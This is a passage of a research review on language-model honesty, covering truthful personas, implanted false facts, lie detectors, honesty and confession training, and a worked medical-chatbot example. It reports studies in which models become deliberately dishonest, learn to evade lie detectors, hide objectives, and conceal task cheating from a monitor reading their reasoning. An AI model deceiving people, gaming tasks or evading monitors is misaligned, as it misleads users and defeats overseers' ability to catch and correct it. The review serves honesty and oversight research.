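If the model's belief has changed, it can be sincere and wrong, and honesty training may only make it state the error more plainly. Developers have to teach it the correct claim again, preferably through many varied documents, since these worked best for implanting false claims.

Lie detectors also need a standard for what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's default belief, which is what it consistently answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They check this by sampling five answers to each question. This works for a prompted character because the ordinary assistant returns when the prompt is removed, but fine-tuning can change the default itself. A Darwin model might deny continental drift in all five answers, and the detector's labels would then count the denial as honest.

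Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other tools. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Training on true answers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether honesty carries over to unrelated topics. They proposed that reliable sources in the pretraining text share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to group these sources into a truthful persona. The model would then answer a question by inferring which kind of speaker is likely and responding as that speaker would.

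They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on the other 164. One copy learned true answers and another learned false ones. Two control copies learned from the same amount of ordinary question-answering data. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The last column covers 83 BigBench questions about misconceptions.

| Training data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
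|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| True answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| False answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

The training questions contained almost no information about the answers to the test questions. A model can't learn that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate from being trained on the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality. If the true answers weren't in the training data, they must have been in Alpaca's weights. Truthfulness also rose when the researchers left whole categories out of the training data, including one that covered health, nutrition and law.

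The small amount of data needed also suggests a change of persona. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, and 20 examples in the prompt produced a substantial gain without changing any weights. This is very little data to teach facts, but it may be enough to indicate what kind of speaker should answer.

The controls rule out the simpler explanation that Alpaca just needed practice at answering questions. Training on TriviaQA's answers, which are also true, lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues suggest that trivia questions lack popular false answers, so a right answer is weak evidence that the speaker is reliable. If so, honesty training needs questions that have popular false answers.

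One weakness is that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model could improve its score by learning to contradict the question. On BigBench, which was used as a check on this, the true answers raised truthfulness by only 5 points and the false answers lowered it by 23, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each score. The evidence that falsehood spreads to other topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truth does.

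The drop to 10% doesn't show whether the false-trained model kept its facts. A retraining test would help settle this.

A toy experiment in the same study suggests how a model could keep both answers. The researchers trained a small transformer on equations from invented speakers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Some speakers usually used the true meanings, others the false ones. Just before the model answered, one probe could read the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and another the false answer with 79–96% accuracy, whoever the speaker was. Probes for an unrelated answer did much worse. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that fit the speaker.

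If persona fine-tuning only suppresses what large models know, fine-tuning them to be honest has to change only which answer they pick. But large models may not always work this way. In the sycophancy experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues, the model did not strongly prefer the right answer at any layer.

### When false answers change more than the answers

Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, dispute that training on falsehoods generally makes a model dishonest. They had Qwen 2.5 32B argue for a conclusion about a blogger's gender from a single post, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on either its right or its wrong conclusions and tested them on unrelated subjects, including the censored Chinese topics that Casademunt and colleagues had used. On those topics, the copies trained on right conclusions and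 those trained on wrong ones scored the same on both measures of deception, and both kinds of training reduced the use of official Chinese framing by about 14 percentage points.

The model might not have known that its wrong conclusions were wrong. To address this, Africa and Pfau selected 34 persuasive but false conclusions. A probe on the model's activations recovered the blogger's true gender in 74% of these cases. Training on this set made the model somewhat less honest about censored topics but had no effect on MASK. Thirty-four examples may be too few to teach the model much.

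The two results are compatible if only some falsehoods suggest what kind of person is speaking. Someone who repeats superstitions and conspiracy theories is probably unreliable about other things too, while a wrong guess about a blogger's gender suggests little about the person guessing. On this reading, training data with few errors could still make a persona less honest if those errors were typical of an unreliable speaker.

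Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found much broader effects when they trained a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% when the training answers were mildly wrong to over 60% when they were most wrong. The model's activations also moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness.

They also taught each of 12 false facts in two ways. For one dataset, they told a model to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the fact was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. The second dataset usually left the model representing the false fact as true, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

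This suggests a trade-off for developers. A model that contradicts what it still represents as true may behave worse in general, but its knowledge is recoverable. If fine-tuning has instead led the model to represent the false claim as true, it may behave better, but honesty training won't correct the error.

Screening the data is unlikely to reveal either problem. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, used to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. The same tools flagged 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

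### Honesty training on dishonest models

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, by a different Wang and colleagues. They compared methods on 32 models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest in various ways, known as model organisms.

The most effective single method was fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, using topics unrelated to the tests. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. For lie detection, asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82. Asking a version of the model trained for honesty raised this only to 0.88. Truth probes, steering and separately trained honest characters did worse than these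 simpler methods.

Even the best combination left about a third of the answers dishonest, though some of those may not have been lies in the strict sense. Cooney and colleagues point out that the Anthropic team counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context, even if it didn't hold that belief while answering.

Casademunt and colleagues adapted the same kind of training data for their censored models in 2026. Those models are a closer parallel to persona models, because their developers trained them for ordinary use and the suppressed facts are about real events. Across ten replies to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking normally gave 26% of the known facts. After honesty training on unrelated topics, with data that contained none of those facts, it gave 73%. Data written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than data from Western models, so the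 facts can't have come from a Western model.

But the honesty of the training data explains only part of the gain. Ordinary chat examples from Alpaca also made the model more truthful, though by a smaller amount. DeepSeek's replies to the same questions made it less truthful. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped. Some methods apparently work by disrupting the habit of censorship, which might also explain why both kinds of training made Africa and Pfau's model less censored.

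This doesn't change the diagnosis, but it matters for the remedy, since training that disrupts one habit could also disrupt the tone the developer wants to keep. A control copy trained on ordinary chat would show how much the honest content adds.

Changing the character without any training was also very effective. In one method, the researchers wrote a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" gave an evasive reply, then had the model continue it as an "Unbiased AI". This also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. For a warm model, the equivalent might be a transcript in which a blunt specialist corrects a friendly chatbot.

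### Training models to admit mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning trains a model to admit errors after it has answered. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes an experiment that trained a model on just 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes in simple questions. The model then disclosed hidden objectives much more readily in unrelated tasks, giving 28–100% of the details, depending on the task. The training changed what the model reported under questioning but didn't stop it from pursuing those objectives.

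Barak, Wu and colleagues discuss a related OpenAI method called confessions, in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer. Dietz and colleagues explain that training rewards the confession's honesty independently of how well the model did the task. A warm chatbot could keep its tone in the reply and list its doubts in the confession.

But an admission is less useful than a correction. The Darwin models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained readily backed away from false claims without giving the right answer. Admissions can also be wrong. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether its last reply contained inaccurate statements, it said yes more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. It did much better when they presented the reply as another model's work.

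Confessions should help most when fine-tuning has only suppressed a fact, because the model can still report it. If the fact is lost, a confession can at most reveal that the answer was a guess, and if the model now treats the wrong answer as true, a confession won't reveal the error.

### Training against a detector

Penalising a model for answers that a lie detector flags could teach it to avoid detection instead of telling the truth.

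*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested this with a dataset of 65,000 examples that paired truthful with deceptive responses. A lie detector helped label which responses the training should favour. With a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The outcome depended on how much the model explored different answers during training, how many lies the detector caught, and how strongly a penalty held the model close to its starting point. With that penalty, training maximises

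average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p's probabilities have moved from p₀'s, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, increasing β from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% with a detector that caught about 68% of lies.

Suppose a warm model gives 100 false reassurances and a detector flags 68 of them (the numbers are invented). Training then penalises only those 68. The model could learn to replace them with true answers, or to make them resemble the 32 the detector missed. The detector might flag nothing afterwards in either case, so the developer couldn't use it to find out which had happened. Sutradhar and Roger had a similar problem when they rewarded a model on nearly the same measure they used to judge its beliefs.

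Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, so a model can also evade it by concealing a lot without asserting anything false. For example, a warm chatbot could stop claiming that a drug is safe and talk only about how worried the user must be.

The penalty's effect would also depend on which of the three explanations is correct. If the fact is suppressed, the penalty might get the model to state it. If the fact is gone, the model has no right answer to switch to, and vagueness is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. The effect is worse if the model's belief has changed. The model then represents the correct answer as false, so a working lie detector would flag that answer and training would strengthen the error.

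The KL penalty is harder to use with persona models. In the experiments, it kept the model close to an honest starting point. If a developer starts from a warm model that already makes errors, a strong penalty preserves those errors. Using the original model as p₀ would avoid this but would also pull the model away from its warm tone.

Penalising only a model's final answers isn't necessarily safe either. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes an experiment in which models had to cheat to complete a task, and training penalised any mention of the cheating in their outputs. The models still completed over 95% of the tasks, but a monitor reading their written reasoning went from detecting the cheating about 80% of the time to about 10%. Developers should therefore keep at least one probe and one set of questions out of training.

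### A warm model with wrong medical answers

Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer and finds that it now gives wrong medical answers. If the company still has the original model, it can send medical questions there while it investigates, whatever the explanation.

It first collects questions that the original model answers correctly in all five attempts and the warm model gets wrong in all five. It sets refusals aside and judges answers by their meaning, so that a chatty but correct reply doesn't count as an error. Say this leaves 400 questions. It runs the tests that take the least effort first, applies each test only to questions still unresolved, and starts every test that involves training from a fresh copy of the warm model. The numbers below are invented.

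| Test | Right answers that return | Still unresolved | Remedy for the answers that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly, without the user's feelings or opinions | 170 | 230 | Consistency training, or a plainer tone for medical questions |
| Offer four options, in four different orders | 90 | 140 | Honesty training |
| Train for honesty on non-medical topics | 60 | 80 | Keep this training if the warmth survives |
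| Retrain on half of the remaining facts and test the other half, then swap | 20 | 60 | Broader retraining on medical questions |

A question passes the second test only if the model picks the right option in all four orders. A model that guessed at random each time would pass about one question in 256, so guessing could explain only about one of the 90. The third test needs a control copy trained on ordinary chat, and the fourth needs some questions that the original model never answered correctly.

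The company then probes and challenges the model on the last 60 questions. Suppose the model defends its wrong answer on 25 of them, even when the warm character is absent, and a probe scores those answers as true. These look like changed beliefs, and the company should teach the correct claims again through varied documents. On the other 35, the model backs down without giving the right answer, and the probe can't separate true answers from false ones. Those facts may be gone. The company should retrain the model on them or give it a medical reference to consult, and train it to say it doesn't know where neither is available.

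Steering is worth trying on those 35 facts before concluding that they were erased. But the company doesn't need to be certain, because teaching the model the facts again would help whether training erased them or only suppressed them very deeply.

Misdiagnosing the other answers would do more harm. If the company assumed that all 400 facts were gone and retrained the model on them, its test scores would recover, but the habit behind most of the errors might remain. The model could then still give a frightened user a comforting wrong answer to an untested question.
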